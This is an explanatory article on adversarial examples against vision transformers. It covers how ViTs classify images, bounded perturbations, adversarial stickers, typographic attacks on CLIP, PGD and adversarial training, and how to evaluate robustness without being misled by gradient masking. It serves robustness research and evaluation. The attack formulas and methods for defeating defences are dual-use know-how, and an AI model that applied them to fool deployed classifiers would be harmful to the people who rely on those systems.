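# Why Vision Transformers Are Fooled by Adversarial Inputs, and Which Changes to the Architecture Make Them Robust

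## How a vision transformer labels an image, and how an attacker changes the label

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches, turning each patch into a vector and passing information between the vectors over a series of layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the design almost unchanged from language models and showed that, with enough training images, it could match or beat the convolutional networks that then dominated computer vision. As with convolutional networks, someone who knows the model can make a ViT mislabel an image by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial input or, more often, an adversarial example.

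### From pixels to a label

The model here is ViT-B/16. The B stands for "Base", the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, with about 86 million weights. The input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 1, so the photograph has 150,528 values. The model divides the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 square patches. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, which is the 16 in the model's name, and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values.

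The patch embedding turns every patch into a token:

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{CLS}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x_i$ is patch number $i$ written out as a row of 768 values, and $E$ is a learned 768 × 768 weight matrix, the same for all patches. (Tokens and patches happen to have the same length in this model size.) $E_{\text{pos}}$ adds a learned vector for each position in the grid, because the later layers have no other information about where a patch came from. The CLS token $x_{\text{CLS}}$ is an extra learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. It gathers information from the other tokens, and the last layer computes the label from it alone. The model now holds 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

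Twelve blocks follow, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{FF}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation. It works on one token at a time:

$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ come from the token's own 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next layer receives each token at a standard scale, however large the token has grown.

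Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. Each block has twelve attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each 64 numbers long, and then computes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The head compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all 197 tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax), and outputs the weighted average of the values for token $i$. Because the softmax uses an exponential, the weights change sharply with the scores. If all scores are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one score by 5 gives its token 43%, and raising it by 10 gives it 99%. The block then joins the outputs of the twelve heads into 768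 numbers and multiplies them by another learned matrix.

Each early layer of a convolutional network combines pixels only within small neighbourhoods. Attention can combine information from the whole image, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight over most of it, while others focus on nearby patches. A change in one corner of the image can therefore affect the CLS token in the first block. The attention weights show where a head draws its information from, but they do not explain the label. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments on language tasks in which researchers substituted very different attention weights and the output barely changed.

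The feed-forward layer treats each token separately:

$$\text{FF}(z) = \text{GELU}(zW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The MLP expands the token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies GELU, and reduces the result back to 768 numbers. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero.

The plus signs in the block formulas matter as much as the layers. No layer replaces a token; it adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. After twelve blocks the CLS token is a plain sum, a decomposition that Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, use to look for the layers and heads behind a wrong label:

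$$z_{12}^{\text{CLS}} = z_0^{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right)$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and feed-forward layers of block $\ell$ added. The starting vector $z_0^{\text{CLS}}$ is the same for every image. Whatever distinguishes a cat from a goose at this position must at some point have come in through attention.

The classification head normalises the sum once more, $y = \text{LN}(z_{12}^{\text{CLS}})$, and computes one score per class, $s = Wy + b$. For ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, there are 1,000 classes. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the highest one gives the label. The model prefers class $k$ to class $j$ as soon as

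$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot y + (b_k - b_j) > 0$$

with $w_k$ and $w_j$ the rows of $W$ for the two classes. An attacker who wants to turn $j$ into $k$ has to push $y$ far enough along this one direction, and keep any third class from overtaking both.

### Three kinds of adversarial input

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, an altered image $x'$ is adversarial if $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \ne f(x)$. In a targeted attack, $f(x')$ must be a class that the attacker chose beforehand. A person must also still give $x'$ the original label, a condition that the formula leaves out but a small $\varepsilon$ more or less guarantees. Two of the attacks below have no such budget, so someone has to look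 at the image to check that the original label still applies.

**Bounded perturbations** may change every pixel value, but none by more than $\varepsilon$ (the case $p = \infty$). Take $\varepsilon = 4/255$. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may shift each value by four levels. If all 150,528 values shift by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

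$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 388 \times 0.0157 \approx 6.1$$

Changing every value in the photograph by 4/255 is very hard to see, but the change has the same Euclidean length as turning 37 values from 0 to 1, which is roughly a dozen pixels going from black to white. Within one 16 × 16 patch, the length is only 0.43. Budgets from different papers can't be compared directly unless they use the same measure, because a budget of 4/255 per value allows a change 388 times as long as a budget of 4/255 in Euclidean length.

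**Adversarial patches** give up on concealment. The attacker replaces a small area of the image with anything at all and leaves the rest alone. (The word is unfortunate here: an adversarial patch is a sticker, and it need not line up with the patches into which a ViT cuts the image. A sticker of 32 × 32 pixels covers four of the model's patches if it sits exactly on the grid and touches up to nine if it does not.) Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made one that works in almost any scene. They pasted a candidate sticker $p$ into many training images $x$, at random locations $l$ and with random rotations and scalings $t$, and adjusted it to maximise the average log-probability of a target class $\hat{y}$:

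$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

where $A$ is the operation of pasting. A convolutional network, VGG16, labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence; with the printed sticker lying next to the banana it answered "toaster" with 99%. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well. Brown and colleagues think the sticker wins because a classifier must settle on one label and so learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately. Their practical point is firmer. A defence against small changes to every pixel promises nothing against a large change in one place.

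**Typographic attacks** need only a written word, and they work on models that have learned to connect images with language. The best known of these models is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images (a ViT in some versions, a convolutional network in others) and one for text, and both output vectors of the same length. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ wrong pairings. CLIP needs no fixed classification head. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", the text network turns the captions into vectors, and the label is the class whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet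 accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using ImageNet's training examples.

Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, and CLIP learned to recognise writing during training. Its developer, OpenAI, found that an attacker with pen and paper could change the label by adding handwriting to the scene. In an example that The Decoder reproduced, the model labelled an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. That model was a convolutional version of CLIP, but the ViT versions fail too. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi", and had 99 models choose between the object and the word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than when the researchers painted over the writing and left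 the note in place. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a larger relative of ViT-B/16, fell from 99.1% to 40.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so it chose the word more often than the object.

It is doubtful how much of this is due to architecture. OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP did slightly worse, at 36.6%, and the accuracy of a single architecture, ViT-B/16, on the attacked photographs ranged from 68% to 92% depending on the training data. In a ViT, though, researchers can look for the route by which the written word affects the label. *Dyslexify* (2025) shifted the attention of certain heads in CLIP from the patch tokens to the CLS token, which reduced the word's influence on the label. Shifting it the other way made the attack stronger. So in these models, particular heads carry information about the word from the patches to the CLS token.

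### How an attacker finds a bounded perturbation

Random noise of four levels per value rarely changes a label. The attacker needs to know which way to shift each value, and the gradient supplies that. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the yardstick for both attack and defence:

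$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model with weights $\theta$ is about the true label $y$. It is usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, so the loss is large when that probability is low.

1. Start at the original image plus random noise within the budget.
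2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$. For each of the 150,528 values it tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network yields all of them.
3. Keep only the signs, and move every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The steepness drops out because each value has its own separate limit, so the attacker gains most by using every one of them.
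4. Project back, which is the operation $\Pi$. Any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to the nearest permitted value, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new image.

With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, a value that began at level 120 ends between 116 and 124, however many steps the attacker takes. Taking several steps helps the attacker because the gradient changes as the image changes. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. Mądry and colleagues tested the same defended network against both attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They measured 56.1% robust accuracy under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven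 steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Later evaluations also use AutoAttack (a fixed set of four attacks) and adaptive attacks designed against the particular defence.

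### Training on attacked images

The same formula serves the defender. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the defender holds the perturbations fixed and updates the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. Because this changes the weights, the trainer generates new attacks for the next batch. With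 seven attack steps, an update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Training a network on images with random noise protects it much less than training it on attacked images. In experiments on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by their one-step attack after ordinary training, and 17.9% after training on such attacks. When they trained it with random noise of the same size instead, the error was 86% to 90%.

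If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation of the training images could fool the network. In practice, PGD finds a strong perturbation but possibly not the strongest, and the loss stays well above zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images attacked at a budget of 8/255. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered images. These are early figures, but adversarial training still usually lowers clean accuracy in exchange for robust accuracy. Very small networks trained adversarially assigned every image to one class. The formula also covers only the perturbations over which the maximum runs, which do not include stickers or handwritten words.

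### Two explanations that apply to any network

The older explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that many small changes to the input add up. They start with a single linear unit, which multiplies $n$ inputs by weights $w$ of average size $m$ and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each shift stays the same size. For the photograph above, with weights of equal size, the change is about $2{,}361\,m$, while noise with random signs mostly cancels and typically changes the sum by about $6.1\,m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks inherit this problem because they consist largely of near-linear parts, which are used because they are easy to train. The success of the one-step attack, which treats the whole network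 as linear, supports this explanation. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on networks made of exactly linear pieces and found that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, with more bends between them in the attack direction than in a random one. That refutes the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is one linear function over the whole distance. Small effects can still add up along a path with bends. In a ViT, GELU and softmax introduce curvature everywhere, so how close the path is to linear has to be measured.

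The other explanation is that the cause lies in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns which predict the label well but which a tiny perturbation can reverse, and that networks learn them because ordinary training rewards anything predictive. They call these patterns "non-robust features", where a "feature" is any function of the input, whether or not a network represents it. In their main experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as some other class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a fresh network on the result. Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the fresh network labelled 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, against 10% for guessing. It still reached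 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the same wrong class, although a network relying on visible shapes would then have been wrong almost every time. The perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that hold for real images. This would also explain why an attack on one model often fools another, since both learn the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and cite adversarial inputs that contain no such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a pattern that helps in one kind of training may be worthless in another, and that only patterns that help in several kinds should count as useful. This objection is more about what to call the patterns than about whether ordinary classifiers rely on them.

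Neither explanation involves tokens or attention. Both came from work on linear models and on networks that predate the ViT, and both should apply to a ViT as well. A more recent proposal, that networks store more features than they have dimensions and so let them overlap, is equally general. None of the three explains how the attacker's change spreads through the network. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared the CLS tokens of 500 images with those of their attacked versions in a ViT-B/16. The two were nearly alike in the first three blocks, diverged in the middle ones and differed sharply in the last three. By the end, a change too small to see had produced a different label. Between image and label, a ViT has features that a typical convolutional network lacks: a single step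 from patch to token, attention weights that themselves depend on the attacked image, and heads that reach across the whole image from the first block. Do any of these make a ViT easier to fool, or would any network with the same training fail in much the same way?

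## Measuring robustness without being misled

Comparing how easily ViTs and other networks are fooled requires measuring their robustness, and errors in these measurements usually overstate it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Evaluators can't test every perturbation, so they run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A weak attack fails often, which can make a vulnerable model look robust. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

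### Before the first attack

The evaluator starts by fixing the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For example, an attacker on ViT-B/16 might want any wrong label, know the weights and the defence, and be allowed to change each pixel value by at most 4/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without such a statement no experiment could refute a claim of robustness. It follows the rule from cryptography that the attacker knows everything except, perhaps, a small secret that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify as such a secret, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing outputs.

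The evaluator must also report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, because a model that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless. Even a modest loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. If the defence can refuse to classify suspicious images, the evaluator must also report how many unaltered images it refuses.

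### PGD with restarts

Because a single run of PGD can miss the worst perturbation, the evaluator runs it from several random starting points and counts an image as robust only if every run fails. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points work well. They also suggest testing convergence by doubling the number of steps. If this changes the predicted label of more images, the original attack was too short.

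PGD can fail even with many restarts, because of its usual loss. If $s_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability after the softmax and $y$ the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other $p_i$ are close to 0. Every term in the gradient is then nearly zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. A defender could cause this by multiplying all scores by 1,000, which makes the model no more robust because its predicted labels stay the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Once they divided its scores by a constant, PGD fooled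 the model on many more images. The defence is an example of gradient masking, in which attacks fail because they lack a useful gradient, even though adversarial inputs still exist.

This can also happen in the softmax inside each of a ViT's attention heads. The derivative of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is at most 0.25. If one of 197 tokens scores 10 higher than all the others, the derivative for that token is about 0.009; if it scores 20 higher, the derivative is less than a millionth. According to Mondal and Jagtap, Jain and colleagues found numbers vanishing in this way in the attention layers of adversarially trained ViTs and rescaled the attention scores to prevent it.

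### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. It catches models that withstood PGD only because someone chose a bad step size.
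- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, $-(s_y - s_t)\,/\,\big(s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{(3)}+s_{(4)})\big)$, where $t$ is a target class and $s_{(k)}$ the $k$-th highest score. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack catches models that mask their gradients through overconfidence. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
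- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. It can catch images on which climbing the loss leads nowhere.
- Square Attack uses no gradient at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help. It catches models whose gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, excluding those with random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Some of the results show why AutoAttack combines four attacks. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so that tiny changes to the input make the output jump. FAB did not fool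 it on any image and APGD-DLR reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, compared with the 52.4% its developers had reported.

A stronger attack can also reverse a ranking. In an undated project report, *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Parmar attacked large ViTs that had been trained without labels, using a budget of 1/255. DINOv2-Giant was more accurate than MoCo v3-Large under PGD (12.1% to 6.0%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack, the stronger attack (3.3% to 3.9%). Neither model is robust at such low accuracies, but testing with PGD alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

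### Attacking the defence itself

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so a new defence may defeat it without being robust. The last step is therefore an adaptive attack, designed for that specific defence. It has to differentiate through the whole defence, including any image preprocessing.

Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative, such as a filter $g$ that removes noise from the image before the classifier $f$ labels it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get round this by running the real filter on the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. Since the filtered image looks much like the original, the simplest approximation is to pretend that the filter does nothing:

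$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. Using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes worked much worse or not at all.

If the defence is random, each pass gives a different gradient. The attacker then averages over $n$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the randomness, a technique called expectation over transformation:

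$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

Suppose the noise in the gradient at some pixel is normally distributed and five times as large as the true value. A single draw then has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws divides the noise by ten, so the sign is right 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues advise first attacking with the randomness fixed. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably flawed.

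Designing an adaptive attack takes judgement, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that it cannot be automated. They recommend starting with plain gradient descent, adding complications only when it fails, and identifying the one or two components on which a complicated defence depends. The loss should also be one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. With some losses, the model may still label an image correctly even when the attack has found the maximum loss.

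### Signs that the attack has failed

Five things in a results table should make a reader suspicious. Most come from lists by Athalye et al. and by Carlini et al.

- A gradient-free attack fools more images than a gradient attack. Someone who has the gradients can also ignore them, so having them should never hurt. If the gradient attack does worse, the gradients are misleading it.
- A one-step attack fools more images than a many-step one. The longer attack has more chances to correct its course, and if it still does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
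- Accuracy stays flat as $\varepsilon$ grows. A budget of 8/255 permits everything that 4/255 permits and a great deal more. If the extra room brings the attacker nothing, the search is probably not using it.
- Accuracy does not reach zero at a very large $\varepsilon$. At 128/255 the attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. The model must then give them all one label, which is right for about 0.1% of ImageNet's test images, and a competent attack will do better still.
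- The evaluator made the attacked images on the undefended model. Such images exploit the weaknesses of the old model, and their failure on the new one tells us little about an attacker who aims at it directly. They are still useful as an extra test: if they fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, its gradients are masked.

As an example, suppose that a developer adds a noise filter to a ViT that labels 78% of unaltered images correctly, and reports these robust accuracies (the numbers are invented):

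| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Square Attack | 66% | 44% | 21% |

PGD is stronger than the one-step attack in every column, as expected. But accuracy under PGD falls by only one point when the perturbation budget quadruples, and at 4/255 and 8/255 Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fools far more images than PGD does. The developer can't claim 57% robust accuracy at 8/255, because Square Attack shows that the figure is at most 21%, and it may be lower. PGD fooled the model on 21% of all images and Square Attack on 57%. If these were entirely different images, the two attacks together fooled the model on all 78% that it had classified correctly, and its robust accuracy is zero. Evaluators should therefore count an image as correct only if the model classifies it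 correctly under every attack, instead of quoting the lowest average. The filter probably explains PGD's weak results, so the next experiment is to replace it on the backward pass.

A defence can still obfuscate gradients even if it shows none of the five signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied one such defence, which adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network. They added it to DeiT-S, a small ViT trained on ImageNet alone, and combined it with adversarial training at 2/255. Under ordinary PGD, robust accuracy was 42.3% without the defence and 44.8% with it. When they averaged the gradient over only five draws of the noise, the defended model's accuracy fell to 40.6%, lower than that of the same model without the defence.

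### How earlier defences fell

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the developers had set, and reduced the accuracy of several to 0%. Of the other two defences, adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it held up better, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

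After that, most developers began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but this did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen later defences, nearly all tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. Most turned out to be no more robust than an undefended model. Developers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many had also combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed a further gain, but the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. If masked gradients weaken the attack used in training, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Anyone who changes a ViT's attention layer and then trains the model adversarially runs the same risk.

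A more recent case is Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024 for convolutional networks. It gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from many of its layers, and combines these with a rule called CrossMax, which ignores the highest scores for each class. The defence looked convincing. It needed no adversarial training, and attacks that started from a blank image produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as they tend to do on robust models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255:

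| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% |

The evaluation used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but sampling error can't explain a fall of fifty points. The largest single drop came from creating adversarial images with CrossMax removed and then testing them on the full defence, which shows that CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient.

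Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack. They altered the model's last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial neighbour, but the attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to show anything about the real defence. Their own first attempt at an attack was also faulty. It ran in stages and measured the budget from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the perturbations grew up to ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check budget and accuracy with a separate program, which takes almost no extra effort.

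To judge a published defence, a reader can start with RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

Early comparisons favoured the ViT. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on publicly available models, none of them adversarially trained. The best ViT kept 59.8% accuracy and the best convolutional network kept 16.7%. Shao and colleagues attributed the difference to the features the models learn. They found that ViTs rely less on fine, rapidly varying patterns in the image, and that adding convolutional layers to a ViT raised its clean accuracy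 but made it less robust.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), by Mahmood and colleagues, is another early study sometimes cited on the same side. But two later papers, including the review by Mondal and Jagtap, report that it found no advantage for ViTs when the attacker has the gradients, with accuracy falling to nearly zero for both architectures.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier comparisons had matched large transformers against small convolutional networks, and that the models had been trained on different data under different schedules. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are of similar size, for 100 epochs on ImageNet, and both reached about 77% clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At $\varepsilon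 = 4/255$, both fell to zero. The transformer's remaining advantage was therefore about four points, at a budget of about a quarter of one brightness level. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round away a perturbation that small.

The training still differed, since DeiT-S had strong data augmentation and ResNet-50 had none. This mattered a great deal for attacks with stickers. When Bai and colleagues pasted up to four optimised textures over at most a tenth of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. This gap is not evidence that attention helps, because ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when they retrained it with two of the augmentations, random distortions and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. CutMix alone accounted for most of the gain, presumably because it gets a network used to foreign objects in the picture.

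Shao and colleagues compared models that their developers had tuned separately. They argue that this is fairer because a single training recipe may suit one architecture better than another. They also found that pre-training on more unaltered images did not make models much more robust, which is evidence against data as the main cause of the gap. Their results are useful for choosing among finished models, because they show how those models behave. Learning whether attention itself protects a model requires holding everything else fixed, and the experiment by Bai and colleagues is better evidence on that question.

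Recent work does not support the early claim that ViTs resist attack better than convolutional networks. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, still call the literature conflicting, but in their own tests PGD at 2/255 succeeded on at least 99.8% of images against each of three models, including an ordinary ViT-B/16. In their 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap conclude that ViTs often handle natural disturbances such as noise and blur better than convolutional networks but are just as vulnerable to deliberate attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that, among adversarially fine-tuned backbones, convolutional ones often did better.

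ViTs and convolutional networks can be equally vulnerable for different reasons. According to Mondal and Jagtap, Mahmood and colleagues found that images made to fool one often leave the other's label unchanged. A perturbation that works on a ViT must therefore exploit something particular to that model, and accuracy figures cannot show where in the network it does so.

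## Tracing a perturbation through the layers

To find where in the network an attack takes effect, researchers run the model on the original photograph and the attacked version, then compare the activations, the numbers that the layers output. Both images show the same scene in the same position, so each token in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. Researchers can measure the two runs using cosine similarity, the logit lens and neuron importance, or change one of the runs using activation patching.

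### Four tools

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For the CLS token after block $\ell$ it is

$$\text{sim}_\ell = \frac{z_\ell^{\text{clean}} \cdot z_\ell^{\text{adv}}}{\|z_\ell^{\text{clean}}\|\;\|z_\ell^{\text{adv}}\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two tokens point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The measure ignores length, which makes sense in a ViT because layer normalisation rescales each token before the next layer uses it. But it treats all directions alike, while the choice between two classes depends on only one direction, $w_k - w_j$. Two tokens with a similarity of 0.99 can lead to different labels if the small difference lies along that direction. The values also need a baseline, because the CLS token starts as the same vector for every image. Before the first block, even the CLS tokens for images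 of a cat and a goose have a similarity of exactly 1.

The logit lens applies the classification head to the CLS token of an earlier layer, as if the remaining blocks did not exist:

$$s_\ell = W\,\text{LN}(z_\ell^{\text{CLS}}) + b$$

The result is a provisional label for every layer, which can show the depth at which the wrong class overtakes the right one. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) adapted the method from language models and also applied it to patch tokens. They scored each token by the rank of the correct class, and the average score rose with depth in all seven ViTs they tested. In the last block of ViT-B/16, 67% of patch tokens ranked the correct class first, although the head had been trained only on the CLS token. The share of images with at least one such token was higher than the model's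 accuracy, so some misclassified images had one too.

The lens is limited because training fits the head only to the last block. A token in an earlier block may hold information about the class along directions that the head doesn't use, so a low score in block 4 doesn't prove that the information is missing. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used the lens on blurred and noisy images. After they fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on such images, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer than it had before fine-tuning. Despite the paper's title, the blur and noise were not optimised to fool the model, so the result may not carry over to PGD.
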